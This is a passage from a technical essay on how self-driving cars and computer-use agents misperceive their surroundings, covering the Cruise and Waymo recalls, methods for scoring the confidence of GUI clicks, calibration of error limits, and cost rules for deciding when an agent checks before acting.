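Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible because it clears the road, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software selected this maneuver using the same faulty tracking. A fallback that developers regard as safe still needs separate evidence that it is safe in the situation, or at least a default for when the evidence is poor. Here that default would have been to stay still. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company acknowledged that the fault could recur after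 a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground.

### Waymo, 2026: closed freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had far more experience. According to the California State Assembly, its cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Yet according to Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Some of the cars may therefore have identified the closure correctly and entered it anyway.

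The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and to slow the car when it *might* be in one. The car therefore takes a small precaution before it is certain, which is nearly the opposite of Uber's rule. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update, and a month later Waymo began offering freeway rides again in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported.

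On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another car had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

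Driving many miles doesn't remove such errors, because most miles are ordinary. A scene that occurs once in ten million miles would have come up only about six times in Waymo's 61.5 million, and no two closures have quite the same signs and cones. Repetition doesn't help either if developers leave out a hazard they could have foreseen. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. A fleet also shares its software, so one flaw can affect many cars at once, as seems to have happened to the seven on 18 May.

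The closures are a small part of Waymo's safety record. The company's own analyses report that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Those analyses are weaker evidence about freeways, which probably account for a small share of Waymo's miles, since public freeway rides ran only from November 2025 to the following May. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still drive into a work zone that most people would recognise.

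## Estimating whether a perception is right

To choose which actions to verify, an agent needs an estimate of how likely each perception is to be right. Most research on this concerns clicks, because benchmarks supply thousands of them with known targets. The estimate is usually a numerical confidence score for each proposed click. The harness carries out the clicks with high scores and holds back the rest. It can refer those to a person or a stronger model, or have the screenshot checked again, as the UI-Zoomer method does by enlarging part of it. Acting only on the more confident outputs is called selective prediction, and the share of clicks the agent carries out is called its coverage.

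A score can rank clicks well without being a probability. If every correct click scores 0.3 and every wrong one 0.2, a threshold of 0.25 separates them perfectly, even though clicks that score 0.3 are right all the time, not 30% of the time. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct click scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong clicks tend to score higher than correct ones.

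An accuracy-rejection curve comes closer to what a developer wants to know. It plots the accuracy of the remaining clicks as the agent rejects more of its least confident ones. The area under the curve (AUARC) also rises with the agent's overall accuracy, so it is useful only for comparing confidence scores on the same agent and the same clicks.

### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested this on ScreenSpot-Pro with three open models, EvoCUA-8B, MAI-UI-8B and UGround-V1-7B. When the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, their AUROCs were 0.395, 0.423 and 0.463 respectively, all below the 0.5 expected by chance. Having each model criticise its answer first gave 0.547, 0.513 and 0.404. Another method, P(True), asks the model whether its click is correct and uses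 the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score. This worked fairly well for MAI-UI (0.760) and UGround (0.736), but EvoCUA scored only 0.435.

A model also assigns a probability to each token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. The average of these probabilities over a whole response can be much higher than the model's accuracy. On ScreenSpot-Pro, EvoCUA's average was 0.83 while its accuracy was 0.35, and MAI-UI's was 0.94 while its accuracy was 0.49. Much of a response is reasoning and formatting, which can be easy to predict whether or not the coordinates are right. On ScreenSpot-v2, which uses everyday applications, both models' averages were within four points of their accuracy, so testing only on everyday applications would not have revealed the problem.

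Results for larger commercial models vary widely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four benchmarks. When the models were asked for a numerical confidence, AUROC ranged from 0.478 for Claude on one benchmark to 0.966 for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2. Gemini's stated confidence on ScreenSpot-v2 was almost all-or-nothing. It expressed little doubt about 125 of 273 clicks, 95% of which were correct, and complete doubt about the other 148, 2% of which were correct.

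That result is impressive, but Gemini's overall accuracy in this test was only 44.7%, while much smaller open models scored above 87%. Kumar and colleagues note that Gemini sometimes mixed two coordinate systems in one answer, so some of its errors may have been in the format of the answer. A model may be more likely to report low confidence for those errors than for a misread screen. All three companies have since released newer models, which a developer would have to test separately. Training can also improve stated confidence, as *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attempts with a method called HyperClick.

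### Sampling several clicks

A model that chooses its tokens partly at random can give different answers to the same question. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses the spread of these answers to measure the model's uncertainty. The method gives the model the same screenshot and instruction ten times, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to 1.0. It divides the screenshot into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and calculates the share of the ten clicks in each square to produce a density map.

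Next, they discard every square whose density is no more than 30% of the highest. Remaining squares that share an edge form a region, which ideally corresponds to one button. Each region's score S is the average density of its squares. If there are M regions, with scores S₁, S₂ and so on from highest to lowest, dividing each score by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Three measures of uncertainty follow:

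- Top-candidate ambiguity compares the two leading regions: U_TA = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁. If there is only one region, it is 1 − S₁ or 0.1, whichever is larger.
- Informational dispersion is the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1: U_IE = −(1 / log M) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.
- Concentration deficit is high when no region dominates: U_CD = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

The combined score is 0.6 U_CD + 0.2 U_IE + 0.2 U_TA. (The published formulas also include a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

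Suppose seven of the ten clicks land in one square on Archive and three in one square on Delete. The regions score 0.7 and 0.3. Top-candidate ambiguity is 1 − 0.4/0.7, or 0.43, dispersion is 0.88, and concentration deficit is 0.42. The combined uncertainty is then 0.51. If all ten clicks land in the same square, the combined uncertainty is 0.02, taking the entropy of a single region as zero.

Discarding low-density squares can hide a small chance of a serious error. If nine clicks land in one square on Archive and one lands on Delete, the Delete square has a density of 0.1, which is below the cutoff of 0.27. The square is discarded, and the combined uncertainty is again 0.02. Ignoring a stray click makes sense if all errors are equally harmful, but a one-in-ten chance of deleting a project would matter a great deal to its owner.

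In tests on six models, Wang and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82. Their score beat the average token probability on all four models whose token probabilities they could use. Increasing the number of samples from five to ten helped, but going to fifteen added little. The method needs only the clicks, so it can be used with any model that a developer can query repeatedly, though it works poorly on a model that gives nearly the same answer every time.

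### Reading the digits of a coordinate

Many models write a coordinate one digit at a time, and the probabilities for each digit already indicate how uncertain it is. Li and colleagues measure this uncertainty with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible tokens at that position. Entropy is zero if one digit has all the probability and about 2.3 if all ten digits are equally likely.

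Doubt about some digits matters more than doubt about others. If a model hesitates between 502 and 508, both points probably lie on the same button. If it hesitates between 502 and 602, they may lie on different ones. Li and colleagues therefore weight each digit's entropy by its place value, which they call Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy, or PACE. For three-digit coordinates:

uncertainty = (100 · H_hundreds + 10 · H_tens + 1 · H_units) / 111

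Reversing the sign turns uncertainty into confidence, and the digits of both coordinates are combined in the same way. The calculation uses probabilities the model already produced while choosing the click, so it needs no further pass through the model.

They illustrate the method with two clicks by EvoCUA in the statistics program Stata. The tens row below is calculated from the averages they report.

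| Entropy | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Tens digit | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Place-weighted average | 0.35 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the model was almost completely uncertain about the units digit, which hardly affected where the click landed. For the wrong click, it had little uncertainty about the units digit but was very uncertain about the hundreds digit. A plain average of the digit uncertainties ranks the correct click as more uncertain. Weighting each digit's uncertainty by its place value reverses the order, giving 0.35 for the correct click, from (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) / 111, and 1.90 for the wrong one. P(True) was 0.98 for both, so asking the model whether each click was right would not have distinguished them.

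The weighting gives about 90% of the total to the hundreds digit, which suits large misses better than small ones. For misses of at least 150 pixels, PACE ranked clicks better than the plain average on all three models. For misses under 50 pixels, such as confusing Archive with Delete in a menu with 36-pixel rows, the plain average did better on two of the three. On EvoCUA, its AUROC was 0.832, against 0.789 for PACE.

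PACE also requires a separate token for each digit and a fixed coordinate scale. Li and colleagues recommend the plain average for models that write fractions, put several digits in one token, or use pixel coordinates that change with image size.

### Cost and access

Li and colleagues compared the methods on the same ScreenSpot-Pro clicks. The table gives AUROC for each model, and compute relative to producing the click once.

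| Method | Cost | What it needs | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 1× | Text | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| P(True) | 2× | Token probabilities | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| SafeGround combined score | 10× | Repeated samples | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Plain average of digit entropy | 1× | Token probabilities | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 1× | Token probabilities | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

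Most of PACE's advantage over SafeGround comes from using the coordinate digits at all. Weighting the digits by place adds 0.022 on average, and for EvoCUA the gain is within statistical noise. The comparison somewhat favours PACE because it covers only coordinates with three digits on each axis. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, that would leave out clicks in the top and left tenths of the screen, where many menus and toolbars are. But when Kumar and colleagues ranked wrong clicks by how far they missed, a SafeGround measure did best in four of five settings.

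A developer with full access to a model can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activations. Among the 27 methods that Kumar and colleagues tested on open models, probes and related methods were the most consistent. The best of these reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and benchmark. Kumar and colleagues did not test PACE, which, unlike a probe, needs no labelled clicks for training.

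Developers who rent a frontier model can't use these methods. According to Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld token probabilities for the models in the study, and no frontier provider gives access to internal activations. The companies could compute PACE or train a probe, but their customers can only sample clicks from the model or ask it questions. The best method available to customers reached AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.73 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.72 to 0.80 on GPT-5.4.

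A method that works well on an open model may also work poorly on a closed one. Kumar and colleagues ranked eight methods on an open model and on the three commercial ones. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Developers therefore have to choose a method based on labelled clicks from the model they will use.

### Turning a score into a threshold

To use a score, the harness needs a cutoff. Wang and colleagues set the cutoff with a calibration set of clicks whose correct targets they know. If the agent accepts *n* of these clicks at a given cutoff and *X* of them are wrong, the false discovery rate is *X*/*n*.

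The true error rate may be higher than X/n, because the calibration set may contain unusually few errors by chance. Ten accepted clicks without an error are weak evidence that the agent never errs. Wang and colleagues therefore use the Clopper-Pearson bound, the highest error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still occur 5% of the time. They choose the loosest cutoff whose bound is no higher than the risk the user accepts. If no cutoff meets this condition, the procedure reports that the agent cannot meet the user's target.

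A strict error target requires many labelled examples. If the true error rate is R, the chance of no errors in *n* independent clicks is (1 − R)ⁿ. Certifying a rate below 1% with 95% confidence requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The agent therefore needs 299 accepted clicks with no errors, or 473 with one error. A target of 0.1% requires 2,995 accepted clicks with no errors. These totals include only accepted clicks, so an agent that rejects half its clicks needs about twice as many labelled examples.

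Wang and colleagues tested SafeGround at risk levels between 34% and 50%, far above a target of 1%. One of the six models could not meet any level below 46%. At the strictest level, the user accepts that about a third of the clicks the agent carries out may be wrong.

The small calibration set is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues calibrated on a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, about 316 clicks. Their most accurate model, Holo1.5-7B, was right on 52% of test clicks, which suggests about 165 correct clicks in the calibration set. If the uncertainty score had perfectly separated those from the wrong ones, the procedure could have certified an error rate of about 1.8%. Many wrong clicks had low uncertainty, so the procedure could not certify a rate close to that.

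The score was still useful for deciding when to use a stronger model. With the error limit set at 34%, Wang and colleagues sent Holo1.5-7B's uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro. The combination was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Holo alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. Its overall error rate of 41% exceeded the limit because the limit applies only to clicks that weren't sent to Gemini.

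Kumar and colleagues calibrated a distance instead of a cutoff. They drew a circle around each click, large enough to contain the centre of the true target 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the radius ranged from 833 to 1,547 pixels across the open models, so the circle covered a large part of the screen and dozens of controls. A circle that size can achieve 90% coverage without helping an agent choose between two buttons.

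### Where the guarantee stops

Kumar and colleagues' circles and SafeGround's error limit depend on exchangeability, meaning that calibration clicks and later ones could be swapped without changing the statistics. The SafeGround tests met this condition because Wang and colleagues randomly split one benchmark into calibration and test sets. Over 100 such splits, the average error rate on test clicks stayed below the chosen limit. A deployed agent encounters redesigned menus and new applications, and its clicks within a task are related. Three hundred labelled clicks from one repeated workflow are therefore much weaker evidence than 300 from unrelated tasks.

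SafeGround's procedure also has a statistical gap. The Clopper-Pearson bound applies to a cutoff chosen in advance, but the published algorithm tries every uncertainty score in the calibration set as a cutoff and keeps the loosest one that passes. With hundreds of cutoffs tried, one may pass by luck. Learn Then Test, the framework SafeGround builds on, treats calibration as a multiple-testing problem for this reason, according to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026). A simple correction for ten candidate cutoffs would raise the number of error-free clicks required for the 1% target from 299 to 528.

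Labels in the calibration set can also be wrong. Yuan and colleagues audited clicks that ScreenSpot-v2 scores as misses. For models with seven or eight billion parameters, 20.6% of these clicks had the right effect, compared with 2.9% for models with three billion. So as models improve, more of their apparent errors are faults in the benchmark. At strict targets, one correct click mislabeled as an error raises the required number of clicks from 299 to 473.

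Even with perfect labels and unchanged software, the limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted clicks. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) makes the general point that calibration of this kind does not show whether a particular prediction is reliable. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 clicks with an error rate of 1%, and 50 of them delete something. All 50 deletions could be among the 100 errors without breaking the limit. A developer could calibrate on irreversible clicks alone, but would need 299 of them, which means going through about 30,000 clicks if one in a hundred is irreversible.

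*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for agents that operate phones, which is calibrated on harm instead of misses. A separate model estimates how risky each proposed action is, and the system carries out the action only if the estimated risk is below a cutoff. Feng and colleagues set the cutoff so that, on average, the share of actions that are both harmful and carried out stays within a chosen limit. To allow for differences between calibration and use, they propose giving more weight to calibration examples from the apps, devices and layouts that the agent encounters most. This can't help with an app missing from the calibration set.

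The budget is looser than it sounds because it is a share of all *proposed* actions. If the agent carries out half of its proposals, a 1% budget allows up to 2% of the actions it carries out to be harmful. If fewer than 1% of proposals are harmful, the agent can carry out all of them and stay within the budget. On Feng and colleagues' set of 150 harmful phone tasks, the harm rate with CORA was 4.37%, slightly above the 3.58% of AutoGLM, an unguarded agent. CORA was much better at intervening in the right places, but a budget for average harm does not limit how bad the worst action can be. KnowNo, a method for robots, uses related calibration to decide when to ask a person.

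### Confident errors

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose an agent should delete "atlas-test" but mistakenly targets the bin icon in the row for "atlas". If all ten samples land on that icon, SafeGround's combined uncertainty would be 0.02, the same as for ten clicks on the right icon.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied language models that give the same wrong answer in every sample. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, and four standard detection methods detected them poorly. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in clicks by the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on ScreenSpot-Pro. More than half of the clicks were wrong, yet agreement between the model's samples predicted whether a click was right with an AUROC of only 0.505, barely better than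 chance. A probe of the model's activations reached 0.889, so the activations contained a good deal of information about its errors that did not show in its samples.

PACE also gives some wrong clicks high confidence, even when its AUROC is good. For one version of UI-TARS, PACE had an AUROC of 0.785 on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 20% of clicks with the highest confidence were 63.5% accurate, but the top 5% were only 40.5% accurate. Raising the confidence threshold for high-stakes actions would therefore have made this agent less accurate. For EvoCUA, by contrast, the top 5% of clicks were 97.7% accurate. Checking the accuracy of the most confident clicks separately is useful because AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

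Asking another model to locate the target is of limited help because different models tend to choose the same wrong element. In the *ConClick* experiments, 64% to 95% of wrong clicks landed on another element, depending on the model and dataset. Among the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases.

Some errors don't show up in any confidence score for the click. An agent may misread the number of open tasks but still be rightly confident about where Archive is, and a scaling fault arises only after the model has chosen its coordinates. In both cases, the coordinate digits can have low entropy and the samples can agree perfectly. Kumar and colleagues advise against using high confidence to approve clicks automatically when the work is irreversible, such as financial, medical and destructive file operations.

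## Deciding when a check is worth its cost

A confidence score estimates how likely a click is to be wrong, but whether the click needs a check also depends on how serious a mistake would be. An agent that is 95% sure it has found the right menu can just click, since opening the wrong one wastes a few seconds. But it should check the details of a $400 payment before paying, even if it is 95% sure they are right.

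### The cost rule

Let *q* be the chance that the perception is wrong, estimated by methods like those in the previous section, and *L* the loss if the agent acts on it anyway. Acting without a check then costs *qL* on average. A check costs *c* in time, computing power or attention. It catches a share *s* of errors, so the errors that slip through still cost *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. It also raises a false alarm for a share *f* of correct perceptions, and each needless stop costs *A*. The average cost with a check is therefore

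*c* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*fA*

This is lower than *qL*, and the check is worth making, when

***q·s·L* > *c* + (1 − *q*)·*f·A***

Suppose *q* is 0.05, *s* is 0.8, *c* is $0.05, *f* is 0.1 and *A* is $1. The left side is then 0.04*L* and the right side is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 1, or $0.145, so the two are equal when *L* is about $3.63. A mistaken menu click costs far less than that, so it needs no check, but a $400 payment that could go to the wrong account is worth checking. False alarms account for about two thirds of the $0.145, so even a free check would lower the break-even loss only to $2.38.

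The rule assumes the agent loses nothing more once it catches an error. If a justified stop also costs a dollar, the break-even loss rises by a dollar, to $4.63.

Now take the menu with Delete one row above Archive, and suppose that rebuilding a deleted project would take $500 of someone's time. Solving the rule for *q* gives the error rate above which a check pays:

*q* > (*c* + *fA*) / (*sL* + *fA*)

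For the project, that is 0.15/400.1, or about one click in 2,700. If deleted projects go to a trash folder and restoring one takes a dollar's worth of effort, the same formula gives 17%, even though the button and the agent's visual perception are the same.

A developer would need about 8,000 error-free clicks to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's error rate is below one in 2,700. It is more practical to check every click that could permanently delete a project, however confident the agent is.

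The loss depends on what the click could do by mistake. If the agent means to click Archive but hits Delete, it destroys the project. The opposite mistake leaves the project intact, and the user can delete it later. If the only concern is confusing these two buttons, the agent needs to check before clicking Archive, even though archiving is harmless, but not before clicking Delete.

### Stopping without a check

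An agent can also hand the task back to the user instead of acting. Under the same assumptions, this costs (1 − *q*)*A*, or $0.95, because stopping is needless only if the perception was right. The table compares the average cost of the three choices.

| Loss if wrong | Go ahead | Check first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.15 | $0.95 |
| $3.63 | $0.18 | $0.18 | $0.95 |
| $40 | $2.00 | $0.55 | $0.95 |
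| $400 | $20.00 | $4.15 | $0.95 |

For the $400 payment, checking is much better than going ahead, but stopping is better still. Even after the check passes, there is a 1.2% chance that the payment is wrong, for an expected loss of $4.62. That is too much to risk to save the user a dollar's worth of trouble. If stopping would cost $10, perhaps because a bill is due and the user is asleep, checking has the lowest expected cost, at $5.00 compared with $9.50 for stopping.

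*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. As the loss grows, the best choice moves from going ahead to checking and then to declining without a check. If the check costs too much, it is never the best choice. A perfect check remains the best choice however large the loss gets, as long as it costs less than (1 − *q*)*A*. The paper covers facts an agent has stored, such as a shipping address a user gave it sixty days ago. The agent can send printed documents there unchecked but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The same reasoning applies to a fact an agent has just read off a screen.

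### The value of information

The cost rule is a simple case of value of information, which Wang and colleagues trace to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. A check is valuable only if its result could change what the agent does.

In the worked example, an alarm raises the chance of error from 5% to 29.6%, and a pass lowers it to 1.2%. Alarms occur 13.5% of the time, so the average chance of error over both results is still 5%. If the agent will click either way, the check uses resources without reducing the expected loss. Wang and colleagues show that a planner which scores checks by how much they reduce the risk of a fixed action will therefore never select one.

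This also explains the $2.38 figure for a free check. In the example, 70% of alarms are false. For losses below $2.38, the agent does better to ignore an alarm and continue, so it has no reason to check.

Several checks can be worth making together even if one alone is not. For the $400 payment with a $1 stopping cost, neither one pass nor two would justify paying, because even after two, the remaining 0.26% chance of error costs $1.04 on average, which is more than stopping. After three passes, the expected loss falls to $0.23. A plan to check up to three times and stop at the first alarm costs about $0.55 on average, which is less than stopping immediately. This works only if the checks fail independently, and three looks at the same blurred digit may all fail in the same way.

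Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a system that calculates the value of the available checks before an agent acts on stored facts. It looks one check ahead and, if it finds nothing worthwhile, two, so it would still miss the three-check plan above. In one configuration, adding the second step raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17% to 100%, and it allowed no harmful actions in either case. When the researchers changed only the size of the loss, keeping the evidence fixed, AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It carried out no harmful high-loss actions, while a version that ignored the loss carried them out in 64.2% of cases.

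On the main benchmark, AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than a policy that chose its checks in advance, and neither allowed a harmful action because of a false stored fact. In a second environment, AMV-Guard again spent less, but 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action and it completed slightly fewer tasks than the fixed policy. Both environments were simulations.

### Looking as one more action

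The cost rule treats a check as a step before the real decision. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a more general framework, the partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP, in which looking is an action like any other. The agent never sees the true state of the world. It keeps a belief, which is a probability *b*(*s*) for each possible state *s*, and updates it after taking action *a* and observing *o*:

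*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) · Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

*T* is the chance that the action moves the world from *s* to *s*′, and *O* is the chance of seeing *o* if it does. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, which accounts for both what the action changes and what the agent learns from it. Most actions both change the world and provide information. Opening a menu, for instance, takes a small step towards the goal and shows what the menu contains.

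In a well-known example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening for the tiger's growl loses 1 point and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure, because 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) exceeds −1 only when *p* is above 0.9. The agent is 85% sure after one growl and 97% sure after two from the same side. Over a long series of games, the best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two growls. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

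Each growl in this game is independent evidence, but repeated looks at one screenshot are not independent. POMDPs are also hard to solve exactly, which is one reason to use simpler rules in practice.

### Keeping the choice open

Deleting a project now rules out keeping it later, while archiving it leaves both choices open. Economists have studied this asymmetry since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considered the irreversible development of land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the 1974 result has the same form as the theory of irreversible business investment.

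If *K* is the value of keeping the project and *D* the value of deleting it, the option value of waiting until both are known is

E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*])

The option value of waiting is never negative, because an agent that learns the values first can choose the better action in each case. Suppose deleting an old project saves $12 in storage, and there is a 10% chance that the project contains work worth $100. Keeping it is worth $10 on average, so deleting it now looks better by $2. If the agent can find out tomorrow whether anyone needs the work, waiting is worth 0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × $100, or $20.80. The option value is therefore $8.80, and the agent should wait if a day's delay costs less than that.

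Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. An agent that pauses for ten seconds and then acts on the same screenshot gains nothing. The argument doesn't depend on disliking risk, since it compares average outcomes.

### When waiting does harm

The rule so far includes only the direct cost of a check. If conditions get worse while the agent checks, the expected harm from the delay belongs on the right side too. If each second of delay adds $0.02 in expected harm, a ten-second check adds $0.20, which raises the break-even loss in the worked example from $3.63 to $8.63. Waiting five minutes for a reply instead adds $6 and raises the break-even loss to about $154.

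*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives language models a game with this trade-off. A model can guess which bag contains a prize or first check a bag, but each check multiplies the reward for a correct guess by a discount factor *r*. If exactly one of two bags contains the prize and the likelier bag has a 60% chance, checking first is better when *r* is above 0.6.

In an emergency, the harm from delay can outweigh every other factor in the rule, as it did when Uber's car waited a second before braking. The agent should then take a precaution that does little harm before it checks. If it sees what looks like fraud on a bank card, it can freeze the card, investigate, and unfreeze it if the alarm was false. The freeze may inconvenience the owner for an hour, but confirming every transaction first would give a thief more time to spend. Freezing the card first works because it is reversible, whereas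 closing the account would need more evidence.

### Estimating the stakes

For a payment, the amount is a natural starting point for *L*. For a deletion, it is the time and money needed to recreate what was lost. Damage to someone's reputation, or a loss that appears months later, is much harder to estimate. AMV-Guard learned some of its losses from the outcomes of training runs. Where no such signal exists, Wang and colleagues say that a person has to set the losses by hand, and they warn that a wrong setting silently moves the boundary between acting and declining.

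A simpler approach is to sort actions into levels. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, use three:

- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may affect other people. Examples are sending an email, posting a review and deleting an account.

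Trained annotators explored 193 websites and labelled 4,939 actions, of which about 1,100 were HIGH. Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could predict an action's level before the click, from either a screenshot with a box around the target or the page's accessibility tree and code. Without further training, OpenAI's o3 recognised 26–51% of HIGH actions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 38–59%, depending on the type of input and the test set. Extended reasoning tended to make the models more accurate overall but worse at recognising HIGH actions.

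Training on 1,982 of the labelled actions helped a lot. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that works from screenshots.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | HIGH actions found before | HIGH actions found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited sites | 26.6% | 84.6% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| New kinds of site | 38.3% | 75.2% | 22.3% | 66.8% |
| New sites of familiar kinds | 42.8% | 87.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
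| New actions on familiar sites | 39.0% | 86.7% | 20.2% | 83.2% |

Before training, the matching text model did better than the screenshot model, finding about 30% of HIGH actions. After training, the two models found roughly the same number, but the text model was less accurate overall.

On new kinds of site, the trained screenshot model still missed a third of the HIGH actions. If a harness checks only the actions this model flags, and the check catches 80% of errors, it will catch about 53% of the errors on HIGH actions, assuming the two kinds of miss are independent. Checking every action would catch 80%. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall intolerable for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in twenty would get through.

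The models also overrated some actions. One rated a "Checkout" button HIGH when it only led to the next page, and another rated a checkbox in a passport application LOW when ticking it had no lasting effect. The Checkout rating may not have been a mistake. *MobileGrail* (2026), which trains similar models for phones, accepts an "unsafe" verdict on a button that looks able to complete a forbidden operation, even if a confirmation page follows. That page isn't visible before the click, and some shops charge the card straight away. Accepting such verdicts seems right for deciding whether to check, though it will cause more interruptions.

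The frontier models in the WebGuard tests are now well over a year old, but models still make many mistakes on a more recent benchmark, *OSGuard*. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) asked models to judge 324 proposed desktop actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, counting actions on the wrong target as unsafe. The best model was right 79.9% of the time. When they used it to guard an agent through 45 complete tasks, the number of tasks that ended with an unsafe result fell only from 17 to 15.

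Estimating stakes for robots involves the same trade-off between missing hazards and raising false alarms. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro found 88.5% of hazards in tests, more than any other model, but raised so many false alarms that planning suffered. The model also has to identify the type of hazard correctly. If it labels a kettle on a wet sink as a slipping hazard, the robot may mop the floor and leave the electrical danger in place.

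### When the misreading hides the stakes

A misreading can cause an error and also make the agent underestimate what that error would cost. Suppose an agent misreads the label "Delete" as "Archive". It assumes that clicking would only archive the project, which someone could undo for about a dollar. Because that is below the $3.63 threshold, the agent clicks without checking and destroys $500 of work.

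The error came partly from how the agent used the rule. *L* is the loss if the perception is *wrong*, but the agent calculated it as if the perception were right. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that an agent must account for its uncertainty, not just act on the most probable state. If the agent gives "Delete" even a 5% chance, clicking has an expected loss of about $25 and a check is clearly worthwhile. But an agent that is confidently wrong may give "Delete" no chance, and the calculation then produces the same low figure as before.

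**Stakes from page structure or fixed rules.** The harness can look up the element at the click's coordinates and rate the stakes from that, ignoring the agent's description. If the page's code names the button "Delete project", the agent's misreading doesn't affect the rating. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize current agents for treating "Confirm Delete" just like "Next". For agents that type commands, they propose a fixed classification in which read-only commands run freely, recoverable ones need a certain confidence, and destructive ones need much higher confidence and a person's approval.

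This is the most dependable remedy where it applies, but a remote desktop or a drawing surface has no useful page structure to consult. Even on an ordinary web page, a button may have no name in the code, or may be called "OK" while only the text above it describes the danger. A button with a harmless-sounding name like "Save" can overwrite a year of records. A fixed list also covers only the actions its author thought of. For robots, a rule such as "move slowly with full glasses" works only if the robot recognises a full glass. A general limit on speed or force avoids that dependence but also slows harmless movements.

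Without a confidence score, an agent can still decide whether to check by listing what the target might plausibly be and assuming the possibility with the highest loss. On a screen, the harness could apply this to positions by treating any click within one row of Delete as a possible deletion.

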